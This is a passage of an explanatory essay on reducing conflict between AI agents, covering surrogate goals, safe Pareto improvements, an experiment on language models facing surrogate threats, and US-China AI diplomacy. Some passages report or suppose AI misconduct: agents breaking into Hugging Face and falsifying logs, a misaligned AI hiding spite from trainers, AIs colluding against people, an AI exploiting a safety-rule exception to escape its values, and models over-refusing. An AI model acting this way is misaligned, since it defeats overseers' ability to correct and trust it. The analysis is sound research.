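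Oesterheld and Conitzer need two assumptions about the delegates to compare the two games. The first is that removing an option that is worse than another, whatever the other side does, doesn't change how the delegates play. The table above therefore represents the original dispute, even though it leaves out the option to disarm. The second is that the delegates play two games the same way if the games differ only in the labels of the options and the scale of the payoffs. The disarmed delegates face the same table under new labels, so if they would have fought a real war, they now fight a simulated one and get 50 each instead of 10. The other three outcomes stay the same. Neither owner can therefore lose by the new instructions, even though nobody has worked out how likely war was.

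In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, Alice and Bob could play either of two versions of Chicken. The second drops a useless option from the first, doubles all the payoffs and adds 4, which makes both players better off whatever happens. Deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete under arbitrary assumptions about how games relate, which means no known method is fast in every case. But under natural assumptions like the two above, a series of simple comparisons is enough, and an efficient algorithm can find the improvements.

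The second assumption is more doubtful because it requires a delegate to bargain as cautiously over a war it knows is simulated as over a real one. A delegate whose instructions define what it wants might do so, but one that recognises that the simulated war has no real stakes might bargain less cautiously.

Simulated war has some human precedents. DiGiovanni mentions single combat, in which two champions fought in place of their armies, and counting coup, a practice among peoples of the American Plains in which a warrior won honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him. Like the lottery Powell describes, a simulated war works only if something binds the loser to the result. A surrogate goal requires less of the other side, because Alice makes no promise and picks the threat that suits her better.

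"Safe" also means only that the parties do no worse than they would have done. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two AIs are negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. A demands half the influence. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Under the SPI, if A refuses, each side instead tries to seize control without using the device. Both AIs prefer that, but people caught between them could still die.

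### Would each side agree to it?

Nobody is worse off if everyone adopts an SPI, but an agent might not want to adopt it if it expects the others to exploit its willingness. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) study this problem in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. Their agents have definite beliefs about one another, maximise their expected utility, and act through programs that can read each other, as in Tennenholtz's program equilibrium.

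Even these agents can fail to reach a deal. Suppose two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their users. The first slot is worth 3 to the first user and 1 to the second, the second slot is the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, neither user gets anything. Each assistant may submit a program that always insists on its user's favourite slot, expecting the other to give way. If both do this, the users don't meet.

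DiGiovanni and colleagues add a second stage by wrapping each program in a renegotiation program, which works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it does whatever it would have done originally.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both sides followed their original programs.
3. If that outcome is wasteful, it proposes a replacement that is at least as good for both.
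4. If the two proposals match, both sides carry out the replacement. Otherwise they keep the original outcome.

The assistants might both propose the third slot, which is better for each user than no meeting. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that an agent never expects to lose by renegotiating, as long as it is certain that others won't punish its willingness to renegotiate. It gains if the proposals match, and otherwise gets what it would have got without renegotiating.

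But the proposals may not match. In the dispute over the resource, A might want to replace war with a 60–40 split and B with a 40–60 split, in which case they would still go to war. This is the SPI selection problem, and it could recreate the disagreement that SPIs are supposed to make harmless.

To get around this problem, each program can announce a set of replacement outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a rule agreed in advance picks one of the best outcomes in the overlap. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome is better for one side without being worse for the other. By the main theorem, under certain assumptions about beliefs, each agent is willing to include enough outcomes in its set that no agent ends up worse off than in its least favourite efficient outcome. DiGiovanni summarises the guarantee as leaving no agent worse off than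 if it had fully conceded to the others' demands.

In the table, a side that concedes to a demand for 60 keeps 40, so A can safely accept any replacement for war that gives B exactly 40 and A at least 40. Likewise, B can safely accept any replacement that gives A exactly 40 and B at least 40. Both conditions are met only when each side gets 40, which is much better than the 10 that each expects from war.

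This outcome wastes 20 of the 100 units, but the waste discourages aggressive demands. If A would fall back on an even split, B could demand 60, knowing that it would get 50 if A refused to yield. With a fallback of 40, B does no better by provoking a clash than by conceding. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that no better outcome can be guaranteed in general, because agents with some beliefs will fail to agree on one.

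The theorem guarantees each side no more than it would get from the worst concession on offer. If conceding could mean giving up the whole resource, that concession would be worth 0. A war worth 10 to each side is better than that, so the theorem guarantees no improvement. It matters most for wars so destructive that both sides would rather have surrendered.

### What the agents have to believe

The theorem depends on two assumptions about punishment. Suppose A is deciding whether to use a renegotiation program. The first assumption is that A is certain B will treat this program the same way as A's original one if B doesn't renegotiate. This seems reasonable, because the two programs behave identically when B doesn't renegotiate.

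A must also be certain that if it adds the fallback outcomes to its set, B won't respond by removing outcomes that A prefers. The argument is that B has no reason to do this, because none of the additions makes B better off at A's expense, so B can't gain by holding out for them.

Both arguments suppose that B responds to the details of A's program. DiGiovanni points out that B might respond to something cruder, such as whether A uses SPIs at all. B may worry that looking too closely at its rivals would make it exploitable, and may have learned to push harder against agents that use SPIs. The published algorithm also offers the fallback to any program of the right type, however aggressively that program renegotiates, so a rival has little to lose by being aggressive. Making the offer conditional on good behaviour appears to solve this problem, but DiGiovanni still wants to check that it makes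 formal sense.

The model also simplifies real negotiations by assuming that the agents choose their programs independently, know each other's payoffs, and can read each other's code exactly. Each agent must also be able to verify what the other's program would have done in different circumstances, so that neither can secretly bargain harder against those who renegotiate. According to DiGiovanni, unpublished work suggests that the core argument still holds when one agent commits before the other, but this needs more careful checking.

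Even agents that accept the mathematical case for a safe Pareto improvement might not adopt one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists signalling aggressiveness as one of three obstacles, alongside the selection problem and the temptation to demand more. An agent that visibly refuses to make conflict less harmful may look tougher than one that agrees to, and some agents may value that reputation more than protection from the harm.

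### Harder demands once conflict is cheap

People who have fire insurance may be less careful with matches. SPIs could have a similar effect on bargaining.

In the example of the two AIs, where a clash meant a real war, locking in a demand for 60 was worthwhile only if the rival was less than 25% likely to have done the same. If a simulated war will settle any clash instead, each side can expect 50 from it. Let *q* be the chance that B has locked in its demand. A can then expect 60 − 10*q* from locking in and 50 − 10*q* from staying flexible, so locking in is better by 10 whatever B does.

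This does little harm if both sides honour the simulation, because clashes become more common but are only simulated. The danger is that a rival refuses to take part. Suppose *q* is 40%. Without simulated war, A would have stayed flexible and there would have been no war. If A locks in its demand because it expects a simulation, and B then refuses to take part, there is a 40% chance of a real war.

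B might therefore agree to an SPI only if it can see that the SPI hasn't made A more demanding. DiGiovanni describes two precise versions of this condition. Participation independence means that A demands what it would have demanded if B had not taken part. Foreknowledge independence means that A demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that B would not take part. An AI could satisfy only the first. For example, A might demand 60% whether or not B takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that B would refuse the SPI.

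Participation independence is enough for the theorem, because it leaves B's bargaining position no worse than if B had stayed out. DiGiovanni is unsure whether agents also need foreknowledge independence. That condition would, however, prevent an SPI from making an AI more demanding towards rivals that refuse to use SPIs, so the SPI could not start a war that would otherwise have been avoided.

Vojtěch Kovařík, whose critique DiGiovanni cites, has argued formally that the condition is hard to meet in practice. For an SPI to work fully as intended, both the agents and their owners must behave as though SPIs didn't exist, including in decisions they make long before any dispute. An owner who expects conflict to do little harm has a reason to choose a more stubborn delegate. Even if nobody intends it, stubborn delegates will spread if owners copy whichever ones earned the most last year. Threateners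 may notice and go back to threatening what people really care about.

A defender can answer that owners should commit to choosing the delegates they would have chosen without SPIs. This may be feasible for a one-off dispute, but over a longer period it becomes hard to say what anyone would have done. DiGiovanni quotes Oesterheld's worry about someone who plans to give an AI a surrogate goal in twenty years and makes many decisions differently in the meantime because of that plan.

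The problem is smaller if an agent adopts the surrogate goal before it sets its demands. An agent that already minds burnt money will be as careful about provoking threats to burn it as it once was about provoking adverts, so it has no reason to demand more. An agent that sets its demands before adopting the goal can set them recklessly, knowing that it will not care about the consequences. Surrogate goals may therefore work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments. This creates some pressure to act early, as in the commitment races described above, but adopting a surrogate goal hastily should do much less damage than making a hasty demand.

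### Choices that lock SPIs out

DiGiovanni expects that advanced AIs will probably use SPIs without outside encouragement. But people or less capable AIs may first make this impossible, or delay it until a conflict has already begun.

Some early choices would remove the incentive to use SPIs. For instance, an AI might lock in demands so aggressive that rivals no longer gain by joining an SPI with it. Other choices would stop an AI from using an SPI even if everybody wanted to. An AI that makes a crude commitment to wage real war whenever a rival refuses its terms can't substitute a simulated war.

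A sensible safety rule could also prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. Suppose developers forbid their AI to change its values without human approval, to keep it from drifting away from what people care about. AIs then fight a war that wipes out humanity, and the developers' AI survives. If it still cares about sentient beings of every kind, rivals can threaten to create suffering digital minds unless it surrenders resources. It could protect those minds by adopting a surrogate goal, but nobody is left to approve the change.

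DiGiovanni suggests adding an exception for surrogate goals when it is impossible to consult humans, and believes this would carry minimal risk of misalignment. That may be too optimistic, because the AI would have to judge whether a change counts as a surrogate goal and whether consulting humans is impossible. An AI that wanted to escape its original values could misjudge both to its own advantage. Developers could reduce the risk by approving a particular surrogate goal in advance.

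### A first test on language models

The April 2026 experiment tested whether language models could treat a surrogate threat like a real one. The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its online directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. A third version of each scenario contains a pointless threat, such as spending the money baking pineapple pizzas.

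For each scenario, the researchers sampled a model's answer 20 times to estimate how often it gave in. An ideal method would make a model give in to the threat of burning money exactly as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary threat. They compared four methods:

- Simple prompting explains surrogate goals to the model and asks it to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples, so that it answers surrogate threats as it answers ordinary ones.
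- Three-step scaffolding uses a program to consult the model three times. The model first decides whether a situation contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responds to the rewritten version.
- The fourth method is the same scaffolding with a model specially trained to do the rewriting.

The scaffolding keeps the three steps in separate conversations so that the model making the final decision is never told that the threat was harmless. If it were told, it might be less likely to give in, and Alice would then have a reason to go back to threatening adverts.

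Fine-tuning matched the original responses best and three-step scaffolding came a close second, while simple prompting did much worse. The comparison between fine-tuning and scaffolding is not firm, because the team fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. That model refused to rewrite threats so often that scaffolding produced usable answers for just 55 of the 101 scenarios, so scaffolding's good results come mostly from other models. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked better than fine-tuning it on those of the more capable GPT-4.

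The team also tested for side effects, using 1,216 scenarios in which nobody had made a threat but a model could prevent money from burning, such as when a bush fire threatens a house with cash inside. Scaffolding changed the models' choices by roughly 1% to 5%, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. Simple prompting changed them by a little over 5% when the models reasoned before answering and by more than 10% when they did not. It also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused to answer more often. Scaffolding avoids most of these problems because it does not intervene when its first step finds no surrogate threat.

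These models date from 2023 and 2024, so we can infer little about current systems from the exact percentages. The researchers also had to adjust the prompts before testing, because some models tended to refuse every threat and others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to ordinary ones.

The experiment tested whether the models conceded equally to both kinds of threat, but not the other conditions for a surrogate goal. Alice never chose which threat to make, so the experiment can't show that threats would move to the surrogate or that a rival would believe in it. The models could also only give in or refuse. A real business might answer hostile adverts with friendly ones of its own, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

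### Do models rule SPIs out?

The Center on Long-Term Risk is now developing tests for a different weakness, a tendency to endorse commitments that would unwisely rule out SPIs. For example, a model might advise a user to make an irreversible threat without considering any safer alternative. DiGiovanni wants to count such cases even when the user asked for the commitment. Other tests would check whether a model suggests an SPI when one would clearly help, can recognise one from a description, and gathers relevant information before making a high-stakes decision.

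The plan in DiGiovanni's agenda is to begin with ordinary conversations, then move on to negotiations between AI agents, and then to richer simulations such as Payne's nuclear crisis game. The Center has since added a guide to running the tests, which builds on some early attempts. The agenda reports no failure rates, but it does say that, in the Center's informal experience, current models are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material.

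DiGiovanni thinks that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and doesn't know how well results from today's models will apply to later ones. The Center wants to avoid changing how models bargain in general, because that could backfire, so it is looking for narrow mistakes that AI companies could easily correct. One possible correction is including good explanations of SPIs in the training data.

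## Does reducing conflict serve both priorities?

People who want to prevent human extinction and people who want to prevent vast suffering compete for many of the same researchers and donors. If reducing conflict lowers both risks, both groups could support the same work. The argument has four premises: conflict contributes substantially to both risks, some interventions reduce both, people with different values can support those interventions, and the work would not happen anyway.

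In *Common ground for longtermists*, Baumann (2020) argues mainly for the first and third premises. He writes for longtermists, who give great weight to how their actions affect the distant future. He calls conflict a key risk factor for s-risks and says it also makes extinction and the collapse of civilisation more likely. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that conflict could waste so many resources that civilisation falls far short of its potential, which would matter even to someone who didn't care about suffering.

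The overlap is partly deliberate. A reader of the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2019 agenda asked whether focusing on s-risks leads to different technical goals, and worried that tying the work to one ethical view might exclude possible allies, such as an AI developer who wants factory farming to spread into space. A researcher at the Center replied that the focus changes which problems come first, but that the agenda favours directions others in AI safety would also value. The agenda is therefore some evidence that interventions serving both priorities exist, but not that most work on s-risks serves both.

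### How much conflict matters to each side

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher and Alignment Newsletter reviewer, considered conflict and executed threats the most plausible path to s-risks. He commented that the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda made sense for people who believe s-risks far outweigh extinction. But he thought people who consider s-risks worse than extinction, though not overwhelmingly so, should expect other technical safety research to achieve more. An AI that doesn't care about people seemed to him a more likely failure, and one that researchers could target more directly.

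Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year of research on conflict lowers the chances of extinction and of an s-risk by one in a million each. A year of research on alignment lowers the chance of extinction by five in a million, but the chance of an s-risk by only 0.2 in a million. If an s-risk is *w* times as bad as extinction, conflict research is worth 1 + *w* and alignment research is worth 5 + 0.2*w*, which are equal when *w* is 5. Conflict research lowers both risks, but it is the better choice only for someone who thinks an s-risk is more than five times as bad as extinction.

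The Center on Long-Term Risk concedes much of this. It says that preventing catastrophic conflict is more clearly important for people who prioritize avoiding the worst outcomes than for other longtermists. It disagrees with Shah mostly about how large the difference is.

One reader objected to Shah that parts of the agenda are also relevant to ordinary safety work. Many methods of supervising AI keep a person involved, so it would be useful to know when people come to believe an AI's commitments. Shah still wouldn't recommend working on those parts, but he revised his comment to say that the agenda might be quite important for strategy research.

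Shah also saw little reason to expect an AI to be immoral rather than amoral. The later experiments on malicious personas weaken that assumption somewhat.

Another commenter suggested that s-risks could be unusually easy to reduce. Most people mildly prefer less suffering, so a small group that cares intensely might sway society without much opposition. This approach seems more promising for suffering in simulations or video games than for extortion, since an extortionist gains from resisting any restriction.

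### Would alignment prevent conflict anyway?

If aligned AIs never fought wars that their overseers rejected, research on alignment might make separate research on conflict unnecessary. In a 2022 analysis from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Jesse Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni ask whether intent alignment is sufficient or necessary to prevent unendorsed conflict, meaning conflict that overseers would reject on reflection.

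Separate work on conflict is redundant only if alignment is both sufficient and necessary to prevent conflict. If aligned systems can still end up in conflict, the work can help when alignment succeeds. It can also help when alignment fails, if conflict among misaligned systems is preventable.

The best reason to think alignment is sufficient is that an aligned AI can ask what its overseers want, and it should be especially careful to do so before doing anything irreversible. For example, before committing to demand 60% of a resource, it can consult them, and they may point out that a rival could be making the same commitment.

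An aligned AI would start a war its overseers don't endorse only if it either lacked some ability it needs for cooperation or misunderstood what they want from a negotiation, and consulting them failed to prevent the mistake. For example, two governments might both want peace but have approved defence AIs that react within seconds and can't prove their intentions to a rival. In a crisis, each AI would have to judge whether the other is about to strike, without time to consult its government. Consultation could also fail because the overseers are dead or because the AI's own advice has distorted what they want.

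Experiments with much simpler systems show how agents can fail to coordinate without malice. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes work by Stastny and colleagues on games like the meeting-slot example, where two agents gain by coordinating but prefer different outcomes. The researchers tested LOLA, a learning method that accounts for how one agent's behaviour changes what the other learns. Agents from separate training runs often reached results that left both worse off than necessary. They avoided this in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which has one obvious way to cooperate.

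Two companies could likewise build AIs that serve their owners faithfully but still clash with each other. An agreement between the companies on how their AIs should bargain might fix this, but aligning each AI more closely with its owner would not. The Center also proposes that the AIs first agree on a common model of their dispute, including how likely each is to carry out a threat. Agreeing on a model would not help if the AIs had already made incompatible demands.

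The argument that alignment is necessary starts from how hard it is to steer a misaligned AI at all. Such an AI might realise that it is in training and behave as its developers wish until it can act freely. Trying to train away its spite would then only teach it to hide the spite.

An AI may acquire its goals before it learns to hide them. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni imagine two AI systems that guard vaults and report to human overseers, who repeatedly keep whichever system earns the higher reward. Each system can do well by lowering the other's reward, so selecting them this way encourages spite. The overseers could remove that pressure by ending the competition, even if both systems still learned to lie. They wouldn't need to know exactly what goal either system would end up with.

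The argument that alignment is not sufficient to prevent conflict is stronger than the argument that it is not necessary. The first requires only ordinary failures of speed, communication or foresight, while the second depends on how goals form in training, which nobody understands well. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni conclude that some work specific to conflict is worthwhile, but allow that alignment research could still be a better way to reduce conflict.

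### Could the work wait?

Future AI assistants might solve these problems much faster than people can, but the Center on Long-Term Risk gives several reasons not to leave everything to them. Alignment may fail before such assistants exist, or developers may build very capable systems without building weaker assistants first. Even aligned assistants may have little time to think if competition moves quickly. They would also have to bargain with other systems over the design of their successors, so people need to understand bargaining well enough to avoid building assistants that do it badly.

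This is a good reason to work now on preventing mistakes that would be hard to reverse, but a weaker reason to settle every theoretical question about bargaining. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni likewise recommend giving less priority to questions that aligned assistants could answer later.

The Center also argues that preventing catastrophic conflict alone should be easier than also achieving everything else people want from AI. It acknowledges that the best way to prevent conflict might still be to work on the more general problem, and that making a misaligned AI peaceful might be harder than preventing the misalignment.

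Its claim that few others were doing this work predates much of the research described above on war games and threats between AI agents. But there still appears to be little work aimed specifically at s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk sought $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget and planned to hire up to three empirical researchers and one researcher to study when its interventions could safely go ahead.

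### Removing spite

Removing spite from AIs is one of the better candidates for an intervention that serves both priorities, because spite makes war more attractive and can make suffering a goal in itself. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, suggest that developers select AIs by how well they score instead of by whether they beat others. Developers could also replace constant-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, filter out human feedback that rewards vengeance, and search for situations that provoke spiteful behaviour. Agents tend to protect their preferences, so a change made early in training might last even if alignment later failed.

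How much developers can achieve depends on how an AI's final goal forms. If early habits become that goal, removing spiteful habits could help, provided developers can predict which habits matter. If the final goal depends mainly on what training rewards, a less competitive reward might work, unless the AI learns to deceive its trainers.

Spite is also hard to distinguish from a useful willingness to punish aggression. Two AIs might cooperate in training because each would punish a single betrayal forever. Neither betrays the other, so the punishment never happens and training never corrects its harshness. After deployment, one misunderstanding could trigger the punishment.

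An AI without spite may also get worse offers. In the first dispute over computer chips, a somewhat spiteful A held out for 60 chips instead of 45, so B could offer 15 fewer if it learned that A was no longer spiteful. If A were an aligned AI, the people it serves could end up with fewer resources.

Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be fairly small, because rivals may not know how spiteful an AI is or may have already settled their demands. They also think removing spite is most likely to make a difference when alignment fails, and few people would mind a misaligned AI getting a worse deal. Overall, they consider the intervention moderately more likely to do good than harm.

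### Channels and treaties between states

States can reduce the danger before any AI can bargain on its own. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the United States and China held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023, in California. At a follow-up meeting in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese delegates dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned to export restrictions. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Even so, the two countries agreed in Peru later that year to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

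The United States and China resumed talks in 2026 as AI systems became more capable. In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that a new dialogue would meet by November. The two governments had also agreed to set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents. The China specialist Paul Triolo, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, suggests that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country could trigger a report. By then, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to falsify the logs.

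Such a channel could prevent an accident from looking like an attack, and it would be much more useful if each side could check what the other tells it. If a Chinese AI agent shut down an American hospital, the United States might at first think it equally likely that China ordered the shutdown and that the agent acted on its own. Suppose China would report 90% of accidents, but would also falsely describe half of its deliberate attacks as accidents. After receiving a report of an accident, the United States should still put the chance of a deliberate attack at about 36%. If shared technical records exposed enough lies that only 5% of deliberate attacks could pass as accidents, that chance would fall to about 5%.

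The channel would also need people to operate it. According to Triolo, both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to assess models and act on their findings, the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process".

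Three days later, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed not to allow major military operations without human involvement, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. It also quotes the researcher Kitsch Liao, who warns that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. An unwritten promise to keep a person involved may do little if that person has only seconds to approve the machine's recommendation.

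None of these measures removes the incentive for preventive war. A treaty could remove it by limiting how fast the stronger side grows, since a small enough shift in power makes a credible deal possible. But both sides would have to verify the limit, and the stronger side would have to accept it while ahead.

The United States and China are far from such a treaty. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official also quoted by VOA, thinks their relationship may not allow much more than the modest results of the September summit. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing, warns that strategic competition could overshadow the dialogue.

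### The interventions compared

The effects in the table are judgements, because nobody has tested these measures on AI systems able to fight a major war. The suffering column covers deliberately inflicted suffering.

| Intervention | Effect on extinction | Effect on suffering | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing spite | Leaves more room for deals, so wars are less likely | Removes a reason to harm others for its own sake | Rivals offer worse terms, or the AI fails to deter aggression |
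| Verification | Prevents some wars caused by hidden strength or doubtful promises | Helps targets distinguish bluffs from real threats | Makes threats more credible, exposes weaknesses or helps AIs collude against people |
| Refusing threats | Small, unless the threat is to kill everyone | Reduces the number of threats if threateners foresee refusal | Careless or already committed threateners carry out their threats |
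| Surrogate goals | Small, unless the threat is to kill everyone | Makes executed threats harmless if threateners switch to the surrogate | Threateners extract more, or don't believe the new goal and threaten people anyway |
| Simulated war | Could prevent a deadly war if both sides accept the result | Prevents reprisals and wartime cruelty, but not separate threats | Encourages higher demands, which lead to real war if a rival refuses to take part |
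| Crisis channels between states | Prevent some escalation after accidents and false alarms | Mostly indirect | A state disguises an attack as an accident, or governments become complacent |
| Treaties between states | Could slow a race or prevent a preventive war | Mostly indirect, unless they also restrict threats | One side cheats, or rivalry lasts longer and allows more threats |

Verification tools that let AIs trust each other also help them cooperate against people. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni mention this danger but leave it out of their analysis. Developers could reduce the danger by letting human overseers inspect any agreement between AIs, though that would slow negotiations.

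Surrogate goals are the clearest example of a measure that can reduce suffering without reducing the risk of extinction. Imagine that A controls a power station B wants, and that B threatens to create suffering digital minds unless A hands it over. If A has a convincing surrogate goal of preserving a harmless file, B might threaten to erase the file instead. A refuses, B erases the file, and nobody suffers. But B still wants the power station and may attack it, and the surrogate goal would not prevent the resulting war, even if that war would kill everyone.

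Refusal involves a different trade-off. An AI that never gives in could save a great deal of wealth, but a single executed threat could still be catastrophic for its victims. Someone whose overriding aim is to prevent extreme suffering might want the AI to give in on that occasion, but a policy of giving in invites more extortion, which could harm everyone else. Combining refusal with a surrogate goal would ease the problem, but only if the threatener had switched to threatening the surrogate.

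Preventing war could increase suffering. Suppose a rivalry between two AI powers carries a 2% chance each year of a war that ends humanity, and a 1% chance of one power carrying out a threat that causes vast suffering. A treaty reduces the yearly chance of war to 0.5% but doesn't change the 1% chance. Over 50 years, the chance of extinction falls from about 64% to 22%, but the chance that at least one such threat is carried out before any extinction rises from about 26% to 35%, only because the rivals survive longer. If the treaty also reduced the yearly chance of such a threat being carried out to below about 0.7%, both risks would fall.

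These figures exclude threats that continue after humanity's extinction, and a treaty between states might well make their AIs less likely to extort each other. Still, a measure that works well against extinction doesn't necessarily work against suffering, even when conflict causes both.

### Checking whether help could do harm

An intervention with a good aim can still make matters worse. DiGiovanni's *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* separates the question of whether changing some feature of the world in a given direction would be good from the question of whether an intervention would produce that change without side effects that outweigh it. DiGiovanni credits Anni Leskelä with the framework.

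Work on AI safety can fail the second test. It might make AI companies complacent, and so increase the danger it was meant to reduce. Or it might prevent an AI takeover but make extinction from another cause more likely, such as a war between great powers with new weapons of mass destruction.

Surrogate goals pass the first test fairly easily, since almost everyone would prefer that executed threats harm nobody. They pass the second less easily, because an attempt to introduce them could change what AIs demand or give threateners more leverage. Someone focused on suffering could doubt that preventing extinction passes even the first test, because a surviving civilisation could spread suffering as well as happiness.

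Many intuitive approaches have unintended consequences, so the Center on Long-Term Risk studies whether its own work on personas and SPIs could backfire. Even a rare failure can outweigh the usual benefit if it is severe enough. For example, an intervention with an 80% chance of preventing 10 units of suffering and a 10% chance of causing 100 would add 2 units on average. The Center therefore wants to identify the conditions under which it could safely put its proposals into practice, and the developments that would show those conditions had been met.

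The Center applies similar caution to its research tools. DiGiovanni describes a benchmark for how well AI systems can do research on SPIs, which the Center plans to use internally by default, partly because training AI systems on it could improve their abstract reasoning more generally. This restraint is sensible, but much of the Center's work on robustness is also unpublished, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the Center has found the most serious ways its plans could fail.

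### What different values recommend

People focused on extinction have the clearest reason to support crisis channels, treaties and alignment research. They also have reason to support work on spite and verification, although by Shah's argument an additional researcher may do more good elsewhere. Surrogate goals matter less to them, except as protection against threats to human survival.

People with suffering-focused views give higher priority to surrogate goals and to preventing malicious preferences. They may value preventing extinction much less, but this doesn't make war attractive to them, because war also raises the risk of deliberately inflicted suffering. Baumann points out that efforts to prevent extinction might make politics more stable, which would also help reduce suffering. He also mentions the more speculative possibility that, if humanity disappeared, an alien civilisation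 with worse values might settle the space we would have occupied.

Many people give special weight to extreme suffering but also want humanity to survive. A contributor to the forum discussion *Why does any particular AI safety work reduce s-risks more* argues that preventing existential catastrophe would make a "long reflection" more likely, a period in which humanity works out its values before taking irreversible steps. Such a period might be the best option even for people focused on suffering, because we currently understand so little about what would reduce it. The same contributor worries that teaching AI human values could make the worst outcomes easier to reach, and admits that people who have built careers in AI safety are probably biased towards thinking the work does good.

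Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, has the impression that longtermists now pay more attention to AI risks other than extinction than they once did. Possible reasons include progress in alignment, the speed of AI development and concern about American government. But the change may also have sociological causes, and Hutchinson is unsure how much to infer from it.

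Groups with different priorities may find it easier to agree on a package of measures than on a single one. In the example of the two AI powers, a suffering-focused group could reasonably oppose a treaty that only prolonged the rivalry, but support one that also required both sides to protect digital minds from threats. The extinction-focused group would lose little by accepting that condition if both sides could verify it easily. If verification delayed the treaty by ten years, a 2% yearly chance of war would become a cumulative chance of about 18%, and the two groups would disagree about whether to wait.
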